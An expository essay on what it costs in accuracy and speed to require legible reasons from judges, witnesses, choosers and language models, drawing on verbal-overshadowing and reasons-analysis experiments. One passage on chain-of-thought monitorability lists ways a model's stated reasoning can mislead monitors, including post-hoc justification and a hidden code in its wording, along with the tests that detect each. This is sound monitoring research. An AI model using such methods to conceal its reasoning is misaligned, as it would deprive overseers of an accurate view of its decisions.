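# Performance Costs of Requiring Legible Reasons from Human and AI Decision-Makers

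## What counts as a demand for legible reasons, and how its cost is measured

A demand for legible reasons requires a person, public office or AI system to give reasons for its decisions that someone else can follow and check. For example, judges write opinions, caseworkers fill in files, and AI developers train language models (programs that produce text) to show the steps that lead to an answer. People make such demands mainly to catch mistakes and abuses, but meeting them can make the decisions worse.

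In an old legal anecdote, a man of good practical sense became governor of a colony and had to preside over its court, though he had no legal training. Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, advised him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. The governor would base his decisions on long experience of people and their quarrels, and he would think of any principle he offered only afterward.

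Suppose the colonists insist on reasons anyway. The governor might decide exactly as before and attach bad arguments to good rulings. He might start to rule only in ways he can defend, and so get more cases wrong. Or explaining himself might expose a prejudice he had never noticed, and his rulings would improve. We need definitions and a measure to tell which of these happens and how large the effect is, whether the decision-maker is a governor, a witness, a welfare office or a language model.

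### Legibility, faithfulness and tacit knowledge

Legibility is how well a given reader, human or machine, can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require the reader to understand the reasoning fully enough to find any error in it. They give a court's written opinion as an everyday example. In their experiments, they measured legibility to people by how accurately a person with limited time could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and they note that this is only one of many possible measures.

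The definition says "a given reader" because a proof that is plain to a mathematician may be opaque to everyone else. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, apply this strictly to the chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. On their legibility scale from 0 to 4, a chain of thought in a different language from the user's question scores 0, however good the reasoning is. Their standard is looser than Kirchner and colleagues' in another respect, because it requires only that the user can follow the text, so confused or wrong reasoning can still score 4.

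A reader may be able to check a stated reason even if it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't match what actually produced the decision. If Mansfield's governor had hired a clever clerk to write his opinions, the colony's lawyers could have checked every step and learned nothing about why he ruled as he did. Conversely, a printout of every number in a neural network's computation would be a perfectly faithful record of how the network reached its output, but almost nobody could find an error in it. Kirchner and colleagues say that either property can exist without the other. They prioritize legibility where the stakes are high because, they argue, a correct answer then matters more than an account of how the model found it.

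Plausibility, a third property, is how convincing an explanation is to people, and readers easily mistake it for the other two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a system with an extra component that learned to write explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe the system's decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that also separates faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the answer, so a decision-maker who reached a conclusion through an error and admits it has given a faithful explanation.

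Legibility is much the easier of the two to measure, because one can hand the text to a reader and see what the reader catches. Faithfulness would require a view of the process itself. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet read a language model's internal computation as a line of reasoning, so researchers have to test for faithfulness indirectly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways in which a chain of thought can fail, with a kind of test for each:

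- The model may settle on its answer and then write a justification. A tester can plant a cue in the question and see whether the chain of thought admits to using it.
- The text may help the model to compute without showing what the model computes. A tester can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer changes.
- The wording may carry a hidden code. A tester can paraphrase the text, which should destroy the code and leave the plain meaning intact.

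Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use the word "faithful" more narrowly, to describe a rewritten solution whose final answer matches the original's. A rewritten solution could pass that test even if every intermediate step were invented.

The governor's trouble was that much of what he knew was tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. His standard example was a cyclist who keeps his balance without knowing how. Polanyi (1966) explained in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that, to correct a given angle of imbalance α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the side on which he is falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Anyone with school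 physics can follow that rule, but it will not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi did think that tacit knowledge could be partly uncovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and he allowed that this may help in training.

### Four things a demand can ask for

Demands for reasons differ in what the decision-maker must produce, so their performance costs may differ too.

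Some demands for legible reasons require a person to describe what he perceived, as when the police ask a witness what the robber looked like. Polanyi remarked that almost any description of a face fits millions of other people, though the witness could tell the right man from all of them at a glance. To capture more of what a witness could recognize, the British police of his day had him assemble a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but they used the result as only one clue among others. Describing something for another person is also harder than making a note for oneself, because it takes further thought to find terms that the other person will understand. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, cite earlier work in which people's descriptions for their own later use were compact and full of private references.

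A demand to justify a choice goes further, since the decision-maker must say why he preferred one option and give an answer that will stand up to criticism. Ericsson and Simon warn that for many ordinary activities a person's motives and reasons may not be available to him, in which case he has to infer them much as an onlooker would. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes accountability as the rules on who must answer to whom for what. The literature on accountability separates process accountability (answering for how one decided) from outcome accountability (answering for how things turned out). Under outcome accountability, a decision-maker can face heavy pressure without having to give reasons, as a fund manager does when his clients look only at his returns.

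Other demands require people to fit what they do to standard categories. A Scottish manufacturer once hired an English dyer, at high wages, to teach his workmen to produce the fine colours the dyer was known for. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, though the common practice was to weigh them. The manufacturer asked him to convert the handfuls into weights so that others could learn the method, but he could not. In such cases the reader wants entries in a common unit, and whatever has no unit is left out. Central governments make this demand on a large scale. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the result, a society arranged so that officials can record and steer it. The term for legibility in his sense is administrative legibility.

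Finally, a demand may ask for a solution that another party can verify. A student who hands in a proof need not say how she found it, but a marker must be able to tell whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this property checkability and divide it into two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires that an honest solver always be right and that the verifier accept its correct solutions. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every incorrect solution, including any that a hostile solver has designed to deceive. Kim and Lee drop the requirement that the honest solver always be right, because a solver can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on the others. This matters for measuring cost because it allows researchers to measure a solver's checkability separately from its accuracy.

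### Before the decision or after it

A demand for reasons can affect a decision only if the decision-maker knows of it, or has begun to meet it, before deciding. If the demand comes as a surprise afterwards, its cost is the time it takes to answer plus any effect on later decisions. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock used the term "predecisional accountability" for cases where people expect to answer for a judgment they haven't yet made, and contrasted it with pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

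The timing of an explanation can mislead readers about whether the demand for it came before the decision. A judge writes her opinion after the hearing, but she already knows during the hearing that she must write one, so the demand is present while she makes up her mind. A witness describes a face after seeing the crime, but before the decision that matters, which is whom to pick out of the identity parade.

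Ericsson and Simon make a related distinction between concurrent reports, which people give while they work, and retrospective reports, which they give when the work is done. They propose that talking changes thinking only if the instructions call for information that the person would not otherwise attend to. Someone who mutters the intermediate sums while adding a column is voicing what is already in mind, but a driver told to name every traffic hazard he notices must also keep sorting what he sees into hazards and everything else. Retrospective questions carry a different risk, since people can only guess about things they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon present their model as a hypothesis that experiments could overturn.

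A developer can design software so that the demand for legible reasons comes after the decision. Kim and Lee use one model to solve the problem without requiring its solution to be clear, then a second model to rewrite the finished solution so that a weaker checker can follow it. A government might similarly have given Mansfield's governor a clerk to put the reasons for his decisions into a clear form.

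### The measure

The legibility cost of a demand, in its simplest form, is a subtraction:

cost = performance without the demand − performance with the demand

Both terms must refer to the same task. A negative result means that the demand helped. Simple as this is, the same result can make very different impressions. Take an invented case in which a decision-maker gets 90% of cases right when nobody asks for reasons and 85% when somebody does. The loss is 5 percentage points. It is also a loss of about 5.6% of the correct answers, since 5 is 5.6% of 90. And errors have risen from 10 in a hundred to 15, which is half as many again. All three statements are accurate, and an advocate can choose whichever suits. The gap between them depends on the starting point, as these invented figures show:

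| Correct without the demand | Correct with it | Points lost | Fall in correct answers | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 5 | 5.1% | 500% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 5 | 8.3% | 12.5% |

For a pharmacist, the rise in errors probably matters most, but for someone picking promising research projects, where most picks fail anyway, the fall in correct answers may matter more. If each of the two percentages in the middle row came from a separate set of 200 decisions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

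The subtraction also leaves out what the reader does with the reasons. If having to give reasons raises the decision-maker's errors from 10 to 15 per hundred decisions, and a reviewer who reads the reasons corrects 8 of the 15 without overturning any correct decisions, 7 errors remain. The measured cost is still 5 points, even though the public is better off with 7 errors than with 10.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining "without the demand", because the comparison group has to do something instead. If one group spends five minutes writing reasons while another decides at once, any difference between them could come from the reasons or from the extra time. Records from real offices are also hard to interpret because staff tend to write the longest justifications for the hardest cases. Comparing long files with short ones would therefore make documentation look harmful even if it had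 no effect.

In machine learning, the choice of baseline can determine whether training for legibility appears to raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems at the start, 90% after training for correct answers alone, and 70% after training for answers that are both correct and easy to check. The model trained for checkability is 20 points more accurate than the starting model but 20 points less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues use the second comparison, and the loss of accuracy measured this way is called the "legibility tax". This comparison is better because a developer who did not care about legibility would have trained for correctness. But the two models should differ only in whether they were also trained for checkability. Kim and Lee concede that in the usual set-up the model has to write its checkable proof without reasoning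 first, and that this may be another main cause of the tax.

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off can be drawn as a graph with legibility to a particular reader on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. Each way of making the decisions is a point on the graph, and the trade-off curve connects the points with the best performance achievable at each degree of legibility using the methods now available. Where the curve slopes down to the right, a decision-maker on it must give up some performance to become more legible. A decision-maker below the curve has room to become more legible without performing worse. For example, a careless official who starts to keep notes may become both easier to check and more accurate, and a model that rambles may lose no performance by writing in order.

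Researchers can't directly observe the curve of best achievable performance at each degree of legibility. An experiment yields two points, and the drop from one to the other is the performance loss from one particular way of meeting the demand. If the starting point was on the curve and the method was clumsy, such as a badly designed form or a poor training procedure, the drop overstates the loss that this degree of legibility requires. If the starting point was well below the curve, finding no drop may mean only that there was unused capacity, and a second demand on the same person could cause a large drop. The curve moves when someone invents a better method or when the reader becomes more skilled.

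Requiring reasons can reduce performance without reducing accuracy. A clerk who decides 20 files a day and gets 90% right might, if he has to write reasons, decide only 15 a day with the same accuracy. The office would lose a quarter of its output. A language model, similarly, needs more computation for each additional word of reasoning. Decision-makers can often maintain their accuracy by working more slowly, and a study that measures only accuracy will then miss the lost speed.

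Forgone options are the hardest cost to measure because they leave no record. An official may never propose the course she believes is best if she could not defend it on paper. Emmons and colleagues mention latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate work in internal numbers instead of words, as a change that could end readable chains of thought. A developer who rejects the design for that reason gives up any performance it would have added, and cannot know how much that was without building it.

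## Describing a face, a taste or a movement: verbal overshadowing

Police ask witnesses to describe an offender. If they later find a suspect, they may ask the witness to pick out the offender from a line-up of the suspect and several people known to be innocent. Psychologists have found that giving the description can make a witness worse at identifying the offender, an effect they call verbal overshadowing. Among the losses in performance caused by requiring legible reasons, this is one of the easier ones to measure, because researchers know which face is right and can count how many people choose it.

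### The bank robbery experiment

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed participants a 44-second video of a simulated bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half of the participants then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the rest listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then saw photographs of eight men, including the robber, and could choose one or say that he was not there.

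Of the participants who had listed states, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. Describing him therefore reduced the rate of correct identification by 25 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Both groups wrote for the same length of time and waited equally long after the video, so neither effort nor delay can explain the gap.

In their fourth experiment, participants described the robber straight after the video and did a 10-minute filler task before the line-up. This time 71% of the control group and 49% of the describers picked him, a loss of 22 percentage points. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 44 points to a loss of less than 1.

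Later studies mostly found smaller losses, and some found none or an improvement. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, pooled 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found an average effect of −0.12 on Fisher's Zr, a rescaled correlation coefficient on which 0 means no effect. Impairment was more likely when the line-up came immediately after the description, and when the instructions pressed people for an elaborate description instead of letting them recall freely.

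### The 2014 replication

The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* then organized a much larger test because the earlier estimate was in doubt. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) converted Meissner and Brigham's data to a loss of about 12 percentage points. They doubted that figure because another researcher had calculated that the published studies contained more statistically significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published.

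Thirty-one laboratories used the original video and photographs, followed a common protocol that Schooler had helped prepare, and registered their plans before collecting data. The control group listed countries and capitals because participants outside the United States might not know the American states.

The organizers had meant to repeat the first experiment of 1990, but their protocol mistakenly followed the order of the fourth, with the description straight after the video and the 20-minute filler task, a crossword, after the description. Schooler and everyone else who checked the protocol missed the error until one of the participating teams spotted it. Before anyone had analysed the results, the editors and Schooler agreed to run a second set of replications in the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories completed it.

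The table gives the differences that Alogna and colleagues report and the average identification rates from *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, by Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Control group correct | Describers correct | Points lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20 minutes, line-up | 31 | 55% | 51% | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.2) |
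| Video, 20 minutes, description, line-up | 22 | 54% | 38% | 16.3 (12.1 to 20.5) |

All 22 laboratories found losses, of about 11 to 29 points, when the description came late. When it came early, the pooled loss was so small that no single laboratory could distinguish its own result from zero, and in ten of the 31 the describers did better than the control group. Zwaan, a psychologist whose laboratory took part, had thought the experiment weak and expected no effect. His team's result, taken alone, was consistent with no effect, although its describers did about 5 points worse than its control group, almost exactly the pooled figure. A laboratory would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a loss of 4 points, but the protocol required only 50.

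The mistake was useful because the two sets of replications differed in little except the order of the tasks, which clearly matters a great deal. But swapping the tasks changed two intervals. The describers waited longer before writing, and they had less time between writing and the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that the implications for police practice depend on which interval causes the harm. If the harm comes from describing a face just before the test, most real witnesses will avoid it, because officers rarely hold a line-up minutes after taking a statement. If it comes from waiting before describing, most are exposed, because few give a description straight after the crime.

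Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, took the results as proof that verbal overshadowing is real and can be large under the right conditions. He also saw in them some support for what he calls the decline effect, the tendency of reported effects to shrink as studies are repeated. He gave two ordinary explanations for it: small early studies are published partly because chance has inflated their results, and later researchers may change a detail of the procedure without realizing that it matters. But he admitted he could not shake the sense that something else might be going on, and he argued that scientists should be free to consider unconventional mechanisms. The figures don't require such a mechanism, because the fourth experiment's estimate of a 22-point loss was so uncertain that it was compatible from the start with a true loss of 4 points.

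### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, review three explanations of the effect, which lead to different predictions.

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first proposed that the words interfere with the memory. A witness who has written that the robber had a broad nose remembers both his face and her description, and she may rely on the description at the line-up. Her original memory of the face should survive. In *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino support this explanation by citing the sixth experiment of the 1990 paper, which assumed that people retrieve the visual memory before the verbal one. When participants had less time to respond, the impairment shrank.

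If this explanation is right, inaccurate descriptions should do more harm than accurate ones, and there is some evidence that they do. In one study that Chin and Schooler review, participants who were made to fill 25 lines with description, even if they had to guess, showed stronger overshadowing than those given gentler instructions. In another, people who went through a long, detailed interview produced more incorrect details, and the more incorrect details people produced, the poorer their recognition tended to be.

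Many other studies, however, have found no link between the quality of a description and success at the line-up. Fazlić and Deljkić (2025), in *The Face Recall and Face Recognition*, found none among 99 students in Sarajevo who watched the original robbery video. The students who picked the right man had given about 7 correct details on average and the others about 8, and both groups gave similar numbers of incorrect details. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the sample was small, a single researcher scored the descriptions, and every participant wrote one, so the study cannot show whether describing did any harm.

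A more serious difficulty is that describing one thing can also impair memory for things participants did not describe, and a wrong word about one face cannot have corrupted the memory of another. Chin and Schooler report an experiment in which participants saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either one impaired memory for both. In another, describing a car made people worse at recognizing a face. In a third, participants who saw 13 faces and described only the last were then worse at recognizing the first 12.

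The second explanation accounts for this spread. People recognize a face largely as a whole but have to describe it one feature at a time, and they may still be attending to separate features when they reach the line-up. If so, any task that directs attention to details should impair recognition, even if participants never describe the face. Macrae and Lewis tested this by showing participants the robbery video and then large letters made up of small ones. Participants who named the small letters did worse at the line-up than a control group, and those who named the large letters did better.

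The effect should also wear off once people return to their usual way of looking. In one experiment it disappeared when participants listened to music or worked on a maze between the description and the test. Chin and Schooler found little direct evidence of the shift itself. Hardly anyone had checked whether people who have just described a face pay more attention to details in whatever they see next.

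Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that describing a face makes people more reluctant to choose anyone from a line-up. Someone who struggles for five minutes to describe a robber may conclude that she doesn't remember him well and say he is not there even when he is, though her memory could be as good as before. If reluctance explains the loss, it should vanish when everyone has to choose a face, and Clare and Lewandowsky found that it did. But other researchers, including Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in their sixth experiment, have found a loss even when participants had to choose, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation in those cases.

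### Line-ups without the culprit

The 1990 experiments and the 2014 replications always included the robber in the line-up. Mickes and Wixted argue in *Implications of Verbal Overshadowing* that this design cannot distinguish worse memory from greater caution, because either would lead fewer people to pick him.

To find out whether describing a face makes witnesses more cautious or worsens their memory, researchers must also test people with a line-up in which an innocent man replaces the robber. More cautious witnesses should be less likely to pick either the innocent man or the guilty one. Witnesses whose memory has got worse will have more trouble telling the two men apart, however willing they are to choose. The difference matters to a court because a more cautious witness lets some guilty people go but also accuses fewer innocent ones.

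In Clare and Lewandowsky's experiments, participants who described the culprit did worse than the control group when he was in the line-up and better when he was absent, as would be expected if describing him made them more cautious about choosing anyone. The mistakes in the 2014 replications are consistent with this explanation. Among participants who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were less likely to have chosen an innocent man and more likely to have said that the robber was not there. The difference was about 12 percentage points with the early description and 15 with the late one.

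Wilson and colleagues repeated both orders of the robbery experiment online with the missing line-ups added. They also ran two versions with a "showup", in which the witness sees a single photograph and says whether it shows the robber. They analysed answers from nearly 3,900 people in all. In the table, a false pick means choosing an innocent suspect when the robber is absent, and each cell gives the describers' result first and the control group's second.

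| Test | When they described him | Correct picks | False picks | Could describers tell guilty from innocent as well as the control group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | Straight after the video | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | Yes, no significant difference |
| Line-up | After 20 minutes | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | No, significantly worse |
| Showup | Straight after the video | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | Yes, no significant difference |
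| Showup | After 20 minutes | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | No, significantly worse |

The judgments in the last column come from participants' confidence ratings. The researchers first counted only the most confident choices, then added less confident ones step by step, and plotted correct picks against false ones. If describers were only more cautious, their results would follow the control group's curve but stop earlier. This is roughly what happened when they described the robber immediately. When they described him after a delay, their curve was lower, so they made fewer correct picks for any given rate of false ones.

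Describing a face therefore seems to have two effects. It made people more cautious in all four experiments, but it made them worse at telling the guilty from the innocent only when they had waited before writing. Wilson and colleagues' two line-up experiments recruited from different groups of people, which weakens the comparison between early and late descriptions. But both showup experiments used students from one university and found the same pattern.

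Witnesses who were sure of their choice remained fairly reliable. In the line-up experiment with the late description, describers who picked a suspect with high confidence were correct 91% of the time, compared with 95% in the control group, and the difference was not significant. A court would learn much more from how sure a witness was when she made her choice than from whether she had described the man first.

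Wilson and colleagues suggest that late descriptions do harm because they are vaguer. After 20 minutes, people used fewer words that distinguished the robber from the other men in the line-up, but about as many that fitted all of them. If a witness relies on a vague description she has just written, it will make her more likely to choose anyone of the right general type. Descriptions can be quite general. Of the 99 Sarajevo students, 97 mentioned the robber's sex and 89 his hair, but only 14 mentioned his nose and 2 his jaw.

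To test the idea, the researchers gave the descriptions to 128 people who had never seen the video and asked them to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Of those who read an early description, 14% chose correctly, against 3% of those who read a late one. That is about nine correct choices against two, so the difference comes from only a few people. Guessing would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the early descriptions gave readers almost no help. The test was hard because investigators choose the innocent men in a line-up to resemble the suspect. Police on patrol may still be able to use such a description to rule out people on the street.

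### Wine, golf and insight problems

Faces are unusual in that almost everyone is expert at recognizing them but almost nobody has the vocabulary to describe them. Melcher and Schooler looked for the same mismatch among wine drinkers in a 1996 study. Participants tasted a wine, either described it or did an unrelated task, and then tried to pick it out from several others. Some rarely drank wine, some drank it but had no training, and some were professionals or had taken wine seminars.

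Chin and Schooler report that describing the wine impaired only the untrained drinkers, who could taste distinctions they had no words for. The trained group had words to match what they tasted, and the people who seldom drank wine perceived too little for a poor description to interfere with. But people who take wine seminars may differ from other drinkers in many ways besides vocabulary, so this comparison cannot prove that training protects against the impairment.

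Melcher and Schooler addressed that problem in 2004 by training their own participants to recognize mushrooms. Some learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye, while others learned concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom then impaired recognition in the first group and improved it in the second. This result supports the wine study's conclusion with a stronger design, although the study was not a replication of the wine experiment.

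Flegal and Anderson looked for a similar effect on movement in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008). Golfers learned an unusual putt, then either described in detail what they had done or worked on an unrelated verbal task before putting again. Describing the putt made it harder for the more skilled golfers to regain their earlier standard, but had no such effect on the less skilled. If the result is sound, reluctance to choose from a line-up cannot explain it, because putting involves no such choice.

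In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks moved from perception to problem solving, asking people to say what they were thinking while they worked on insight and analytic problems. Analytic problems can be solved step by step, but insight problems can't, and their solutions tend to come when the solver sees the problem in a new way. Talking reduced success on the insight problems but did not affect success on the analytic ones. Unlike participants in the other studies, these participants gave concurrent reports, as people do in think-aloud research.

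None of these extensions is as well supported as the robbery experiment. The 2014 replications tested only how well young white adults recognized one white robber, and Zwaan afterwards called for coordinated, preregistered experiments with other materials and tasks. Schooler himself writes that he found effects more easily at first than later in his work on insight problems, analogies, music and maps. The early estimates for faces shrank in later studies, so the true effects in these areas are probably also smaller than the first studies suggested, and some may not exist.

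### Experts who have to give reasons

These studies do not establish that experts should be excused from explaining themselves, because describing a face is different from justifying a decision. The witness saw the robber once, for less than a minute, and has to recognize him again. A doctor who explains a diagnosis draws on years of cases and does not have to pick the same X-ray out of eight. No participant in the robbery, wine or golf experiments had to defend a choice, so we cannot learn from them what happens when someone starts to prefer the option that is easiest to defend.

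The studies are more relevant when an expert must put a perception into words shortly before judging it, as when an art dealer has to fill in a form on the brushwork before saying whether a painting is genuine. If the wine and mushroom results hold, the form is most likely to impair the judgment of a dealer with a good eye and little technical vocabulary, while a dealer trained in the terms might judge just as well or even better. Requiring more detail than the dealer can supply would probably do more harm, as it did with the witnesses who had to fill 25 lines.

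Mansfield's governor is harder to classify. He might have perceived that a litigant was lying from signs he could not name, and trying to list them before ruling might have misled him. The results on analytic problems suggest that putting thoughts into words does little harm when the work is already done in steps, as in adding up a disputed account. For cases that depend on perception, the simplest precaution is to record the expert's judgment before asking for a description.

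## Explaining or justifying a choice before making it

Explaining a choice before making it can change what a person chooses. A shopper who likes one painting but can't say why may buy another because she can give more reasons for it. Her explanation will be honest and easy to follow, but she may have bought the wrong painting.

### How looking for reasons can change a choice

Psychologists who expect that explaining a choice beforehand will make it worse start from the view that people often don't know what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Some participants in those studies did not realize that something had influenced them. When asked for reasons, such people tend to give ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible.

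Timothy Wilson (not the Wilson of the line-up experiments) later proposed how this could spoil a decision. Suppose that a woman likes a Monet at first sight. Many features of the painting contributed to her reaction, which can be a good guide to what she will enjoy even if she doesn't know how much each feature mattered. When asked why she likes it, she notices that some of the colours are unpleasant and that the subject, a haystack, is rather boring. These points are easy to put into words, so she gives them more weight than before and overlooks the features she can't name. She then adopts the less favourable opinion that her reasons imply and buys something else. Over the next few weeks she stops thinking about reasons, returns to her usual way of looking at pictures, and regrets the purchase.

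Giving reasons can harm a choice when the reasons that are easiest to state favour a different option from the one the person first preferred. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* gives the example of a car buyer, who may find it easier to justify a choice by fuel consumption than by the image the car conveys. Reasons that agree with the first reaction don't cause this harm, even if they are wrong. A man who likes a painting for its composition but thinks he likes it for the colours will still buy it.

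### Jams and college courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) looked for this effect among 49 students who tasted five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had already judged the jams, and according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory protocols, a panel of seven had ranked these five 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university, so both groups spent time giving reasons.

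Wilson and Schooler then compared the students' order of preference with the experts'. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among the students who had analysed the jams.

In their second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and their choices were compared with the opinions of students who had evaluated those courses. Some participants analysed why they felt as they did about the courses. Others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew people towards poor criteria, while rating everything made the courses look more alike, presumably because almost any course has some good points and some bad ones. The result for the raters matters to anyone who designs forms, because offices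 that want defensible choices often tell staff to score every option on every criterion.

### Posters, and regret some weeks later

Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for a matter of taste, since a student who enjoys the jam that the tasters placed 44th has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, conceded this and instead measured how satisfied people later were with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats with humorous captions. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and got an unexpected chance to choose one to take home.

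The experimenter told the women they would not have to hand in their reasons, put the sheets in a bin, and left the room while they chose. Any change therefore probably came from working out reasons rather than from wanting to look sensible to a reader.

| Measure | Control group | Wrote reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the two paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
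| Chose a painting to take home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later (standardized, average 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction score came from telephone calls to 40 of the women. A different experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. Just before choosing, the women who had written reasons had rated the poster they went on to pick at least as highly as the control group rated theirs.

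A research assistant later sorted the reasons, and they also fit the proposed mechanism. The women had found about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, though women who had not looked for reasons hardly ever wanted one. Their ratings closely matched their reasons, with a correlation of 0.93. The reasons would therefore have passed a check for faithfulness, but the match probably arose partly because the women had changed their opinions to fit what they could say.

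The study was very small. Of the 22 women who wrote reasons, 14 took a painting. About 21 would have done so if they had chosen as the control group did, so the effect on choice amounts to about seven people. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups is about 10 to 54 percentage points. Women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than the control group (−0.10 against 0.23), which is puzzling if regret came from choosing a humorous poster. Perhaps some of them had picked the wrong painting. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues say that the groups, once divided by choice, are too small to tell.

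### How much the jam study can bear

The jam study is also small, and its measure is unstable for any one student. A student who ranked three of the five jams as the experts did but swapped the best and the worst would score −0.6. The study has also not been tested on the scale of the robbery experiment's 31-laboratory replication.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise further doubts about the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have relied on whatever they could still remember and name. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the delay caused some of the harm, as it may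 have when witnesses waited before describing the robber. Newell and Shanks also suspect that students tried to make their ratings consistent with their reasons in case someone checked. That is less likely in the poster study, where the women rated the posters anonymously after seeing their reasons thrown away.

Their broadest complaint is that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse, rather than less like somebody else's. They describe one of the better ones, an experiment by Nalini Ambady. She had shown earlier that people who watched three ten-second clips of a college teacher could give ratings that correlated above 0.70 with those of students the teacher had taught for a whole semester. In the later experiment, one group rated each teacher immediately, one counted backwards by nines while watching, one spent a minute listing reasons before rating, and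 one waited a minute without giving reasons. The people who listed reasons were much less accurate than everyone else. The other three groups were about equally accurate, so the delay alone can't explain the loss.

People's predictions about their own behaviour provide another check, because they can be compared with what people later do. In 1995 Wilson and LaFleur found that people who analysed their reasons for acting or not acting in a certain way became less accurate at predicting whether they would do it, but more confident. Their confidence would therefore have misled anyone who took it as a sign of sound judgment.

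There is only poor evidence that people should stop deliberating about complicated choices and let the unconscious decide, as some writers have argued from the jam study. In an early experiment on choosing among four imaginary cars, 60% of people who had been distracted with anagrams picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. Newell and Shanks report that a later experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction under any condition tested. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* lists other failures to reproduce the advantage, and one experiment in which people who deliberated for as long as they liked chose at least as well as those who were distracted. So a person who can't explain her choice may still have gained by thinking about it, and the harm in Ambady's experiment came from having to produce reasons.

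Psychologists also disagree about whether the influences people fail to mention are unconscious. Newell and Shanks argue that people who choose on impulse and people who analyse their reasons are both aware of the immediate basis for their choice, but that the basis differs. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Whoever is right, if asking for reasons leads someone to replace a good basis for a decision with a worse one, the decision will be worse.

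### Thinking aloud and explaining

Results from research on problem solving better support asking people to explain themselves. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who talked while they worked with others who did the same task silently. Those who simply thought aloud did about as well as the silent groups. The average effect was a correlation of −0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero even after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual. People told to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than the silent groups. All kinds of talking tended to slow people down, even when it didn't reduce their accuracy.

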